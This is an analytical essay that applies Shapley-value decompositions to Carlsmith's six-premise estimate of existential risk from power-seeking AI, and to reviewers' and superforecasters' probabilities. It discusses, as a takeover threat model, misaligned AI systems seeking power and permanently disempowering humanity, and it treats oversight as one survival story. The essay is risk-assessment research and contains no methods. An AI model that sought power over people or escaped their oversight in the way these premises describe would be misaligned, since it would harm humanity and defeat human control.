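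People may trust a share too much even when the starting point is stated. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of the Shapley value that differed in how they represented a missing input. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, some with the explanations and some without. None of the versions made their decisions more accurate, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. Analysts judging a transaction are in a different position from readers of a philosophical argument, but they at least had a correct answer to check against, which someone who reads that Alignment Difficulty accounts for 30.9% of the fall does not.

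## How the order and number of premises change the shares

Five of Carlsmith's six probabilities depend on the order of the premises, because each is conditional on the premises before it. If he had begun with Disempowerment and asked about Possibility last, a consistent set of answers would still multiply to 5.14%, but the six numbers would be different, and so would the shares. Averaging over the 720 orders doesn't remove this dependence, because those orders only determine when each number replaces its starting value. Alignment Difficulty's number, for example, is 40% in all of them, which is its probability given Possibility and Incentives.

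### Numbers and events

An invented argument with two claims, A and B, shows how much the order can matter. A has a 50% chance of being true. B has an 80% chance if A is true and a 20% chance if A is false, so its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%. The chance that both are true is 40%, and the argument can start with either claim.

| Order of the argument | First number | Second number | Product | A's log share | B's log share |
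|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A: 50% | B if A is true: 80% | 40% | 75.6% | 24.4% |
| B, then A | B: 50% | A if B is true: 80% | 40% | 24.4% | 75.6% |

A and B play identical roles, yet whichever comes first gets three times the share of the other. The first claim's share includes all the doubt that the two have in common, while the second's includes only the doubt that remains if the first is true. Using log probabilities doesn't prevent this, because a premise's log ratio is the same no matter when its number is changed, but reordering the premises changes the numbers themselves.

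The Shapley value can also average over the orders in which an argument's claims can be added. The calculation starts with no claims, adds them one at a time, and records the probability that all the claims added so far are true. A lowers the logarithm of that probability by 0.693 if it comes first and by 0.223 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, −0.458, which is half of the total, and B gets the other half.

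This calculation divides the result among the events that the claims describe. The shares in the tables above come from dividing the result of Carlsmith's argument among the numbers he wrote down, which treats "65% given premises 1 to 3" as a standalone quantity. Dividing among the events is closer to what most people want when they ask which premise matters, because they are asking about the claims and not the order in which Carlsmith took them.

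But dividing the events takes far more information. In the two-claim example, it required the probability of B if A is false, which isn't used to calculate the product. Six premises form 64 sets, counting the empty one, and the calculation requires, for each set, the probability that all its premises are true. Carlsmith's six estimates determine only seven of these probabilities: those for the empty set, Possibility alone, the first two premises, the first three, and so on. They don't determine, for example, the probability that alignment is difficult and humanity loses control, whether or not there were strong incentives to build the systems.

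His three-premise version gives an eighth probability, 35% for Alignment Difficulty when Possibility is true and nothing is assumed about Incentives. If we grant Possibility, we can now take Incentives and Alignment Difficulty in either order. Both are true with probability 0.80 × 0.40 = 32%, so the probability of strong incentives if alignment is difficult is 0.32/0.35 = 91.4%.

| Order of the argument | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | Incentives' log share | Alignment Difficulty's log share |
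|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives first (Carlsmith's order) | 80% | 40% | 19.6% | 80.4% |
| Alignment Difficulty first | 91.4% | 35% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Average over both (events) | | | 13.7% | 86.3% |

The incentives premise loses almost a third of its share when we divide the events, but the ranking stays the same because Carlsmith thinks these two premises are only loosely connected. The later premises are probably much more strongly connected, but he published no such numbers for them.

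### If every premise entails the ones before it

We can fill in all the missing probabilities by assuming that the premises are nested, so that each can be true only if all the earlier ones are. APS systems can't disempower humanity through runaway power-seeking unless they seek power, and they can't seek power unless someone can build them. The probability that all the premises in a set are true is then the running product at the latest premise in the set. For instance, the probability that Possibility and Disempowerment are both true is 5.41%, the same as for Disempowerment alone.

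Economists know this structure as the airport game. A runway long enough for the largest aircraft in a group also serves the rest, so serving the group costs as much as serving that aircraft alone. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that an existing proposal for setting landing charges gives the Shapley value. All aircraft split the cost of the stretch that the smallest one needs equally, all but the smallest split the cost of the next stretch, and so on. *Fair Ride Allocation on a Line* (2020) applies the same rule to passengers who share a taxi along a straight road, with everyone still in the car paying an equal part of each stretch.

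With premises, the "cost" is the fall in the logarithm of the probability. Each premise splits the cost of its own step equally with all the later ones. Wei and Wei give the rule in a form that is easy to apply from the top of a list:

φ_i = φ_(i−1) + (c_i − c_(i−1)) / (n − i + 1)

Here c_i is the total fall up to and including premise i, and n is the number of premises. Possibility's share is a sixth of the first step, 0.431/6 = 0.072. Incentives' share is the same 0.072 plus a fifth of the next step, 0.223/5 = 0.045, for a total of 0.116.

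| Premise | Fall at this step | Premises splitting it | Each one's part | Shapley value (size of fall) | Share, nested events | Share, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 0.431 | 6 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 2.4% | 14.5% |
| Incentives | 0.223 | 5 | 0.045 | 0.116 | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 0.916 | 4 | 0.229 | 0.345 | 11.6% | 30.9% |
| Power-Seeking | 0.431 | 3 | 0.144 | 0.489 | 16.5% | 14.5% |
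| Disempowerment | 0.916 | 2 | 0.458 | 0.947 | 31.9% | 30.9% |
| Catastrophe | 0.051 | 1 | 0.051 | 0.999 | 33.6% | 1.7% |

If the premises are nested, Catastrophe moves from the smallest share to the largest, although Carlsmith is nearly certain of it given the other five. An existential catastrophe of this kind already implies the other premises, so anyone who considers Catastrophe first will assign it a probability of 5.14%, and the other premises won't lower the estimate any further. The ranking is the same on the probability scale, where the shares rise from 6.1% for Possibility to 24.2% for Catastrophe.

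The shares would rank in the same order for any six estimates, because a later premise's share includes everything in an earlier premise's share and possibly more. The ranking therefore depends only on the order in which Carlsmith lists the premises, though his estimates still affect the sizes of the shares.

Some of Carlsmith's premises fit the nested idealisation better than others. In his comments on Soares's review, he says that a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment are part of basically any story of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Incentives and Alignment Difficulty fit less well, since people might build dangerous systems without strong incentives, or mishandle a problem that was easy to solve. Strict nesting would put Alignment Difficulty at 32% given Possibility alone, and Carlsmith's figure is 35%, so the idealisation is only slightly off there.

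Catastrophe is the bigger problem, because its wording can be read in two ways. It can describe an event, in which humanity is disempowered and this turns out to be an existential catastrophe, so the premise entails the disempowerment. Or it can be a judgement about how bad such a disempowerment would be, which could be correct even if it never happened. On the second reading, the premise has a 95% chance of being true whatever else is true. Its share drops back to 1.7%, and Disempowerment, now the last of five nested premises, has 53.2%. Changing the reading therefore moves almost a third of the total from Catastrophe to the other five premises, even if nobody's opinion about AI changes.

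### Merging and splitting premises

Carlsmith could also have written the same argument with fewer premises, for example by merging Power-Seeking, Disempowerment and Catastrophe into one premise with a probability of 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 24.7%. The product of all the premises would still be 5.14%. The table compares the three premises' joint share with the share of the merged premise.

| What is divided | Scale and starting point | Joint share of the three | Share once merged |
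|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Log-probability, from certain | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| Numbers | Probability, from certain | 46.8% | 43.5% |
| Numbers | Probability, from false | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Nested events | Log-probability | 82.0% | 68.7% |

Merging the three premises into one leaves their combined share unchanged only if the division uses log-probabilities, because the logarithm of the merged premise's 24.7% is the sum of the three separate logarithms. The merged premise's starting value must also be the product of the three original starting values. If each of the three started at 50%, the merged premise would have to start at 12.5%.

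If every premise starts as false, a group's share is the number of its premises divided by the total number of premises, so an author can reduce a topic's share by covering it in fewer premises.

With log-probability, merging or splitting premises doesn't change a group's total share, but it can change how individual premises rank. In the six-premise version, Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment tie for first place. After the merger, the combined premise leads with 47.1%, and Alignment Difficulty is second with 30.9%. Alignment Difficulty could also be split, because it contains the claims that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones and that the dangerous ones look attractive to deploy anyway. If Carlsmith had listed these separately and been equally doubtful about both, each would have a probability of 63.2% and a share of 15.4%, and Disempowerment would rank first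 alone.

It is therefore safer to say that doubts about what happens after dangerous systems become tempting to deploy account for 47.1% of the log fall than to say which single premise ranks first. The ranking depends on how Carlsmith divided the argument into premises, but the 47.1% stays the same however that part of the argument is divided.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics object to multiplying a long list of probabilities at all. In a 2016 Facebook post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage 50%, which put Trump's chances at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction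 markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's numbers.

Yudkowsky allowed that a low initial probability might have been reasonable, but he objected to the method. He saw in it three errors that Carlsmith later worried about in his own argument: failing to imagine that the earlier stages had happened, overlooking other routes to the outcome, and preferring middling probabilities.

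Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, worried that the number of steps had largely produced Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Soares noticed that 5% lies between these figures, close to their geometric mean.

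Soares then tested himself by making quick estimates for the six-premise version. They were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%, compared with 77% for his three-premise version. At least one of the differences is an inconsistency. He put Incentives at 100%, so assuming it should not have changed his estimate for Alignment Difficulty, but he gave that premise 95% in the three-premise version and 90% in the six-premise one. The shares changed more than the total did. Possibility accounts for 61.3% of the fall in log probability from certainty in the three-premise version and 43.9% in the six-premise one, although he gave it 85% both times.

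**Failing to imagine the earlier stages** makes the later probabilities too low. When the starting point is certainty, it therefore makes the later premises' shares too large. Yudkowsky thought the markets' 74% must have come from something like 90% for one of Trump's last two stages and 80% for the other. Replacing 50% and 50% with those numbers lowers the two stages' joint log share from 33.3% to 10.6%.

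Carlsmith's estimate for Disempowerment is the most suspect in his list, because it is low and the premise comes fifth. In a reply to Soares, he said he had been thinking of revising it to reflect a closer link between a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment. A revision would break the tie between Disempowerment and Alignment Difficulty, which each have a 30.9% share because both are estimated at 40%. If Disempowerment were raised to 70%, for example, its share would fall to 14.8%, Alignment Difficulty would have the largest share at 38.0%, and the product would be 9.0%.

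The error of choosing middling probabilities makes the shares more equal. Silver's six stages, at 50% each, all get one sixth, so the shares don't show which stage was the main obstacle. Suppose Carlsmith shaded all his estimates towards 50%, and his real opinions are twice as far from it in log-odds. His real probabilities would then be 77.5% each for Possibility and Power-Seeking, 94.1% for Incentives, 30.8% each for Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, and 99.7% for Catastrophe.

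The product of these more extreme numbers is 5.3%, almost the same as before, because the low estimates fall while the high ones rise. But Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment now have shares of 40.2% each, and Incentives has only 2.1%. A bias towards the middle can therefore distort the shares badly even when it barely changes the total.

Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) defends the method. Kaufman had written a blog post estimating the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work, and Yudkowsky had called it a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman answers that his probabilities were conditional and he saw only one main route to success. He gave the most obvious alternative, reviving the frozen body instead of scanning the brain, less than 0.1%. He also denies wanting a low answer, since he had decided beforehand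 what probability would make him sign up.

Kaufman agrees that it is very hard to imagine having watched several surprising things happen, and he counts this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he wants more evidence than two examples before calling the method a fallacy. Businesses routinely multiply the rates at each stage to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product, and he says this works much better than guessing the final rate directly.

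That defence of multiplication is fair, but it is hard to apply to Carlsmith's estimate. A business can calculate its conditional probabilities by counting how many of the people who reached one stage went on to the next, but nobody has observed a world where Carlsmith's first four premises all came true.

Carlsmith replies that some arguments do need many things to happen. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thinks the skill is to divide an argument where its real uncertainties are, and to make whatever links the premises a premise of its own. He suggested that fast AI progress and the world's general incompetence at handling such problems could be such links. He regards three premises as close to the minimum for AI risk.

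Carlsmith is right that the number of premises alone doesn't make an argument fallacious. But following his advice could improve the argument and still change the shares considerably, because a new premise about the world's competence would take over some of the doubt now assigned to Power-Seeking and Disempowerment.

### Conditions for survival

Soares was not reassured by Carlsmith's restatement of the argument as six ways for things to go right, because any one of the six is enough for safety. Giving each a probability of one half therefore puts the chance of survival at 63 in 64. He wanted a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gave an example with invented numbers.

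| Condition for survival | Probability | Share of the log fall from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 years to prepare | 50% | 46.5% |
| The technical problem of alignment is fairly easy | 75% | 19.3% |
| Researchers take alignment seriously and are competent | 60% | 34.2% |
| All three | 22.5% | 100% |

The chance of survival is 22.5%, so the chance of catastrophe is 77.5%. The shares now divide the reasons for pessimism. Time to prepare ranks first and the technical problem ranks last, whereas Alignment Difficulty ties for first in Carlsmith's argument.

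Carlsmith found the exercise useful but objected that humanity doesn't strictly need all three conditions to survive. It might survive with less than 20 years' notice, for example, and researchers who weren't especially competent might still solve an easy problem. His objection is sound, and it is similar to the usual complaint about his own argument. Multiplying the probabilities understates the chance of survival, or of catastrophe, when some of the conditions for it are optional.

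Lasting safety requires that no developer ever deploys a system that takes over, which is hard to achieve if there are many developers over several decades. Readers may overlook this because the phrase "some deployed systems" can lead them to picture one system and ask whether it would take over. Those who consider every deployment may assign higher probabilities to Power-Seeking and Disempowerment. These premises would then have smaller shares of the fall from certainty because readers judged the danger to be greater.

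### Routes that skip a premise

Whatever the scale or starting point, the six shares divide only the 5.14% risk that requires all six premises to hold. If Carlsmith's allowance for other kinds of power-seeking catastrophe is two percentage points, his total is 7.14%, and 28% of that total falls outside the six shares. Carlsmith and Soares both mention one route to such a catastrophe, in which someone accidentally deploys a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. Soares put more weight on such surprises than Carlsmith, who doubted that they made up anything close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

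One route can be worked out roughly from his published numbers. His 35% for Alignment Difficulty without assuming Incentives implies 15% if there are no strong incentives. If the last three premises are as likely on that route as on the main one, its probability is

0.65 × 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.247 = 0.48%

The two routes together have a probability of 5.62%. Without Incentives the risk would be 2.41% instead of zero, so Incentives is no longer necessary, and this breaks the six-way tie that results when every premise starts out false. Incentives contributes only when it moves last, and then adds 3.21 points, so its Shapley value is 3.21/6 = 0.54 points, or 9.5% of the total. The other five premises get 18.1% each. Equal sixths are correct for the main route, but they don't show that all six premises are equally necessary for catastrophe.

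Carlsmith's argument also leaves out the misuse of obedient systems and cases in which misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews earlier work on AI-assisted biological and chemical attacks, and on gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of politics, the economy or culture. The total excludes the risk from such attacks, so a large share for Alignment Difficulty can't show that alignment matters more than preventing them.

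### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might survive. They describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
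- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity survives if any of these stories comes true, so doom requires all four to fail. The probability of doom is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. This has the same form as Carlsmith's product, with "this survival story fails" in place of each premise. Cappelen and colleagues compare it to four coin tosses in which humanity dies only if every coin lands tails.

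The paper works through several imaginary people's estimates. Three of these people give every story the same chance if the earlier ones fail, while two others consider some stories more likely than others. Among the first three, a 90% chance for each story gives a 0.01% probability of doom, 50% gives 6.25%, and 10% gives about 66%. Each story's share is a quarter in all three cases, so you can't tell an extreme optimist from a pessimist by their shares.

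| Survival story | Alignment fan: chance of success | Share of log fall | Cultural plateau fan: chance of success | Share of log fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 6.9% | 5% | 7.0% |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 14.6% | 30% | 48.4% |
| Alignment | 50% | 45.2% | 20% | 30.3% |
| Oversight | 40% | 33.3% | 10% | 14.3% |
| Probability of doom | 21.6% | | 47.9% | |

(The shares, which Cappelen and colleagues did not calculate, start from certain doom.)

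These shares are calculated in the same way as Carlsmith's but are easier to interpret. A large share for a survival story means that the story provides much of the hope, as the name suggests, whereas a large share in Carlsmith's estimate marks a doubtful premise and not a source of danger.

The order of the stories still affects which one gets credit for saving humanity when more than one would have done so, as when science would have stalled and governments would have banned the research anyway. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to being stranded on a desert island when two companies each send a boat and you can board only one. They point out that which boat rescues you makes no difference to the chance of survival, because the calculation counts the second company's boat only when the first company doesn't send one.

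The order of the premises changes their shares. Let A be "company 1 sends no boat" and B be "company 2 sends no boat", with the probabilities from the two-claim example at the start. A gets 75.6% of the fall in log probability if it comes first and 24.4% if it comes second.

The layers may also fail together. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the survival stories, Grossi (2025) argues that for someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another, the structural relationships between the layers make doom more likely than it first appears. Such relationships raise the later failure probabilities and so shrink the later stories' shares, as in Carlsmith's argument.

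Carlsmith's product is too low if he has missed a route to catastrophe, whereas the product in *AI Survival Stories* is too high if there is a fifth way to survive. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a category for other survival stories. If the person who gives every story 50% also gave the new category 50%, the probability of doom would halve to about 3.1%, and each original story's share of the log fall would drop from 25% to 20%.

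In any case, the two totals estimate different risks. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, while Carlsmith stops at 2070, and they include destruction by terrorists using powerful AI. Their "alignment" is also broader than the opposite of his Alignment Difficulty, since it covers any goals that keep powerful systems from destroying humanity, however hard those goals were to produce. The alignment fan's 45.2% is therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 30.9%.

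## Dividing a disagreement or an uncertainty among the premises

A group of superforecasters and a group of researchers and philosophers who reviewed Carlsmith's report have given their own probabilities for his six premises. The Shapley value can therefore show which premises account for a group's disagreement with him, or for disagreement among its members.

### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. Twenty-one of them, ten classed as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, separately estimated probabilities for the premises and the conclusion in September 2022. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could challenge each other, and others joined in. It reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's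 last forecast.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Log ratio | Share, log-probability | Share, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% | +0.21 | −6.5% | −9.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | +0.12 | −3.7% | −5.6% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 58% | +0.37 | −11.6% | −18.3% |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 25% | −0.96 | 29.8% | 36.6% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | −2.08 | 64.9% | 63.5% |
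| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | −0.87 | 27.0% | 33.7% |
| Product | 5.14% | 0.21% | −3.20 | 100% | 100% |

The first three shares are negative because the superforecasters are more pessimistic than Carlsmith about those premises. They think dangerous systems are more likely to be feasible, wanted and hard to make safe. If they had used his numbers for the last three premises, their product would have been 10.3%, twice his. The last three premises, which cover what happens after people are tempted to deploy such systems, therefore account for more than the whole disagreement.

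The disempowerment premise accounts for almost two thirds of the gap on both scales. The superforecasters give a 5% chance that AI power-seeking which has already done a trillion dollars of damage will go on to permanently disempower humanity, compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards their total, partly because the arguments in the written reviews had not persuaded him. He was especially reluctant to defer on Catastrophe, which he considers largely a question of philosophy or ethics. A good forecasting record is weak evidence about whether a world run by AI systems would be a bad one. If he is right, Catastrophe's 27.0% share of the log gap has little to do with forecasting.

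### The direct answer of 1%

When the superforecasters were asked directly for the probability of the whole scenario, their median was 1%, nearly five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. The fall from Carlsmith's 5.14% to 1% is 1.64 on the log scale, whereas the table divides the fall of 3.20 from 5.14% to that product. If we accept the direct answer, almost half of the disagreement in the table disappears.

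One reason for the mismatch is that the six medians can come from six different people, so perhaps nobody holds that set of opinions. Some superforecasters also gave totals that didn't match the product of their own premise estimates. In the first round, one AI expert's six numbers multiplied to 0.4%, but that expert put the total at 15%. Another's multiplied to 0.007%, but the stated total was 5%.

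A steady bias towards low products, such as the multiple-stage fallacy that Good Judgment's survey asked about, would not explain both this mismatch and the opposite one in the first round. The first-round medians were 67.5%, 85%, 50%, 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%, which multiply to 0.9%, while the median direct answer was 0.3%.

The shares depend on which premises we adjust to reach 1%. We could raise Disempowerment alone from 5% to 24%. No other premise could be enough by itself, because it would have to exceed 100%. We could also multiply each of the last three premises by 1.69.

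| Adjustment to the superforecasters' medians | Power-Seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (product 0.21%) | 29.8% | 64.9% | 27.0% |
| Disempowerment raised to 24% (product 1%) | 58.4% | 31.3% | 52.9% |
| Last three raised equally (product 1%) | 26.5% | 95.2% | 20.9% |

(These are shares of the log fall from Carlsmith's estimate. The first three premises have negative shares in every row.)

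Disempowerment could therefore rank third, with 31.3%, or account for nearly everything. Any adjustment confined to the last three premises leaves their combined share larger than that of the first three. The unadjusted first-round medians also put Disempowerment first, with 61.9% of the log fall, followed by Power-Seeking with 44.1%.

### The spread among the other reviewers

Open Philanthropy had also asked researchers and philosophers to review Carlsmith's report. Nine of them gave a number for every premise. Soares used the three-premise version, and two others left a premise blank.

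| Reviewer | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | Power-Seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
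| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Comparing them two at a time would take 36 separate divisions. A single division is possible if we measure the spread of all their totals and split that. The usual measure is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. On the log-probability scale, each premise's share of the variance is

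share of i = Cov(ln p_i, ln P) / Var(ln P)

Here P is the product of a reviewer's probabilities for the premises. The covariance, Cov, is the average across reviewers of ln p_i's deviation from its mean times ln P's deviation from its mean. It is large when the reviewers with a low P also gave premise i a low probability.

This simple ratio is a Shapley value. Suppose the reviewers agree on every premise at first, so that their totals have no variance, and then disagree on one premise after another until all their real numbers are in place. When premise i joins a set J of premises on which they already disagree, the variance changes by

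Var(ln p_i) + 2 × Σ over j in J of Cov(ln p_i, ln p_j)

Any other premise j comes before i in exactly half of the orders, so averaging over the orders halves each covariance term and cancels its factor of 2. The Shapley value of premise i is therefore the variance of ln p_i plus the covariances of ln p_i with the other five logarithms, which equals the covariance of ln p_i with ln P.

*Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) proves this for the returns on a portfolio of investments, and *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021) derives the same formula. The method also does not require choosing a starting value. Every premise starts from agreement among the reviewers, and it makes no difference whether they agree on 50% or 100%, because adding the same constant to the logarithm of every reviewer's estimate does not change the variance.

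The variance of ln P among the eight reviewers other than Thorstad is 2.63. The covariance between Disempowerment and ln P is 0.66, so Disempowerment's share of the variance is 0.66/2.63, or about 25%.

| Premise | Share of variance, eight reviewers | Share with Thorstad added |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 20.4% | 0.7% |
| Incentives | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 24.7% | 47.5% |
| Power-Seeking | 17.2% | 6.2% |
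| Disempowerment | 25.2% | 36.3% |
| Catastrophe | 10.9% | 0.1% |

No premise stands out among the eight. Disempowerment and Alignment Difficulty have practically equal shares, and Possibility is not far behind. This ranking is fragile, since dropping Garfinkel, who put Alignment Difficulty at 15%, would cut that premise's share to 11.8%. The small share for Incentives is easier to trust, because the reviewers' estimates for it are fairly close together and only weakly related to their overall estimates.

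A premise's own spread is a poor guide to its share of the disagreement. The reviewers differ more about Power-Seeking, on the log scale, than about any other premise, but it ranks only fourth by share. The anonymous reviewer gave it 10%, far below everyone else, but gave 80% or 90% to Possibility, Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, so this reviewer's low estimate mostly offsets the high ones. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues describe the same effect in investment, where an asset that moves against the rest of a portfolio can have a negative share of the portfolio's risk.

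They also prove that merging several assets into one doesn't change their combined share of the variance. The last three premises therefore account for 53.3% of the reviewers' spread however finely we divide that part of the argument. This doesn't hold for shares of the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

### How one reviewer changes the result

Adding Thorstad's estimates nearly doubles Alignment Difficulty's share and almost eliminates Possibility's. He gave Alignment Difficulty 0.1%, about 1/530 of the other eight reviewers' geometric mean, and Disempowerment 0.5%, less than 1/100 of theirs. The variance rises from 2.63 to 17.2, and because variance uses squared distances, his estimates alone account for 77% of the new figure.

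The shares for nine reviewers therefore mostly reflect how Thorstad's estimates differ from those of the other eight. If we divide the log gap between his estimates and the geometric means of theirs, instead of the variance, Alignment Difficulty gets 51.1% and Disempowerment 38.1%, close to the 47.5% and 36.3% in the table. Possibility gets almost no share because he gave it 75%, a little above the others' average, while his total was far below theirs.

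Even the difference between two tiny probabilities can change which premise ranks first. If Thorstad had put Alignment Difficulty at 1% instead of 0.1%, Disempowerment would have ranked first, with a share of 42.7% to Alignment Difficulty's 36.9%. His total would have been 0.0002%, still by far the lowest of any reviewer's.

On the probability scale he is not unusual. His total is within half a percentage point of Garfinkel's, and adding him slightly lowers the variance of P. The outlier on that scale is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose product of 43.5% accounts for more than half of the variance among the other eight. Switching from logarithms to percentages would therefore make the result sensitive to an extreme pessimist instead of an extreme sceptic.

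None of this is a reason to think Thorstad is wrong. But what divides the nine reviewers from one another is different from what divides Thorstad from the other eight, and a single set of shares for all nine doesn't separate the two. It is better to publish both columns.

### One person's uncertainty

The variance shares describe differences between people's estimates, but each person may also be uncertain about their own estimate. On the log scale, Carlsmith's own range of about 0.1% to 40% is wider than the range of the eight reviewers' products, 0.4% to 43.5%.

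The premises behind the reviewers' disagreement need not be the ones behind each person's uncertainty. If every reviewer gave Catastrophe 80% but none felt sure of that number, the premise would have no share of their disagreement but might have a large share of each person's uncertainty. Dividing Carlsmith's uncertainty would require his range for each premise and some idea of which estimates he would revise together.

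The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by the pseudonymous writer Froolow, uses disagreement between people as a stand-in for uncertainty. Froolow entered it in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that wanted to know whether its estimates of AI risk were wrong. The essay follows a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord applied to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations.

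Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The questions resembled Carlsmith's, but they were conditional on the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), had no 2070 deadline, and separated accidents from deliberate misuse. For each of 5,000 simulated forecasts, Froolow picked one answer to each question at random, usually from different people, and multiplied the answers.

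Froolow's main result was a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, given that someone invents it. Multiplying the average answer to each question instead gives 18.7%. About half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, while roughly 5% were at 50% or more. Froolow explains the low figures by how multiplication treats low and high answers. A single answer of 1% keeps a forecast from exceeding 1%, and no other answer can raise it, because even 100% leaves the product unchanged.

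The asymmetry is real, but it doesn't justify the 1.6%, which is a geometric mean of the simulated odds. A commenter pointed out that the ordinary average of the same simulations is 9.65%, and argued that this is the number to bet on. Suppose someone thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The event then has a 25% chance of happening, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9.0%, so a person who bet at 9.0% would lose money on average.

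Froolow replied that the choice of average mattered less than the whole distribution, and compared the problem to a house with either a 1% or a 50% yearly chance of catching fire, depending on which electrician wired it. In this analogy, the owner should find out who did the work instead of planning for something in between. This is a good reason to look at the distribution when the answer can be found, but it doesn't lower the chance of a fire in the meantime.

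Another objection was that the method makes the multiple-stage fallacy worse, because a few people's overly low answers can pull down many of the simulated forecasts. The same procedure would have raised the estimated risk if the model had listed conditions for survival instead of conditions for catastrophe. Froolow accepted that the model's structure was a separate source of uncertainty and narrowed some of the essay's claims to this one kind of catastrophe.

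Froolow also asked which questions best separate low-risk forecasts from high-risk ones. The essay's summary and conclusion give the difficulty of alignment as the answer, but its detailed analysis supports Disempowerment. Froolow adds that Disempowerment explains almost all of the difference between the whole sample and the 14 self-described experts, whose average answers multiply to 29.6%. But its Shapley share of that log gap is only 62.4%, and another 22.5% comes from the experts' greater confidence that nobody will deliberately use AGI to cause a catastrophe.

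### Why mixing people's answers matters

A team from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for modelling uncertainty. Users move a slider for each premise and can compare their results with the reviewers'. The model can also replace each single number with a range, whose width depends on how much the reviewers disagreed about that premise.

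Widening the ranges around Carlsmith's numbers reduces the median risk from about 5% to 0.75%, much as in Froolow's essay. The mean hardly moves. For two uncertain probabilities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + Cov(x, y)

where E is the mean. If the two are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product depends only on the two means, however wide the ranges are. The team concluded that the apparent fall in risk was an illusion, because a single probability of catastrophe corresponds to the mean and not to the median. It also noted that describing the problem as a list of conditions for survival would reverse the illusion and make greater uncertainty look more dangerous.

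Both Froolow and the Analytica team treat people's answers to different premises as independent. Froolow admits that the method is very fragile if they are not, and in the reviewers' table, people who doubt one premise tend to doubt others. Garfinkel's estimates, for instance, are well below average on Possibility, Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment.

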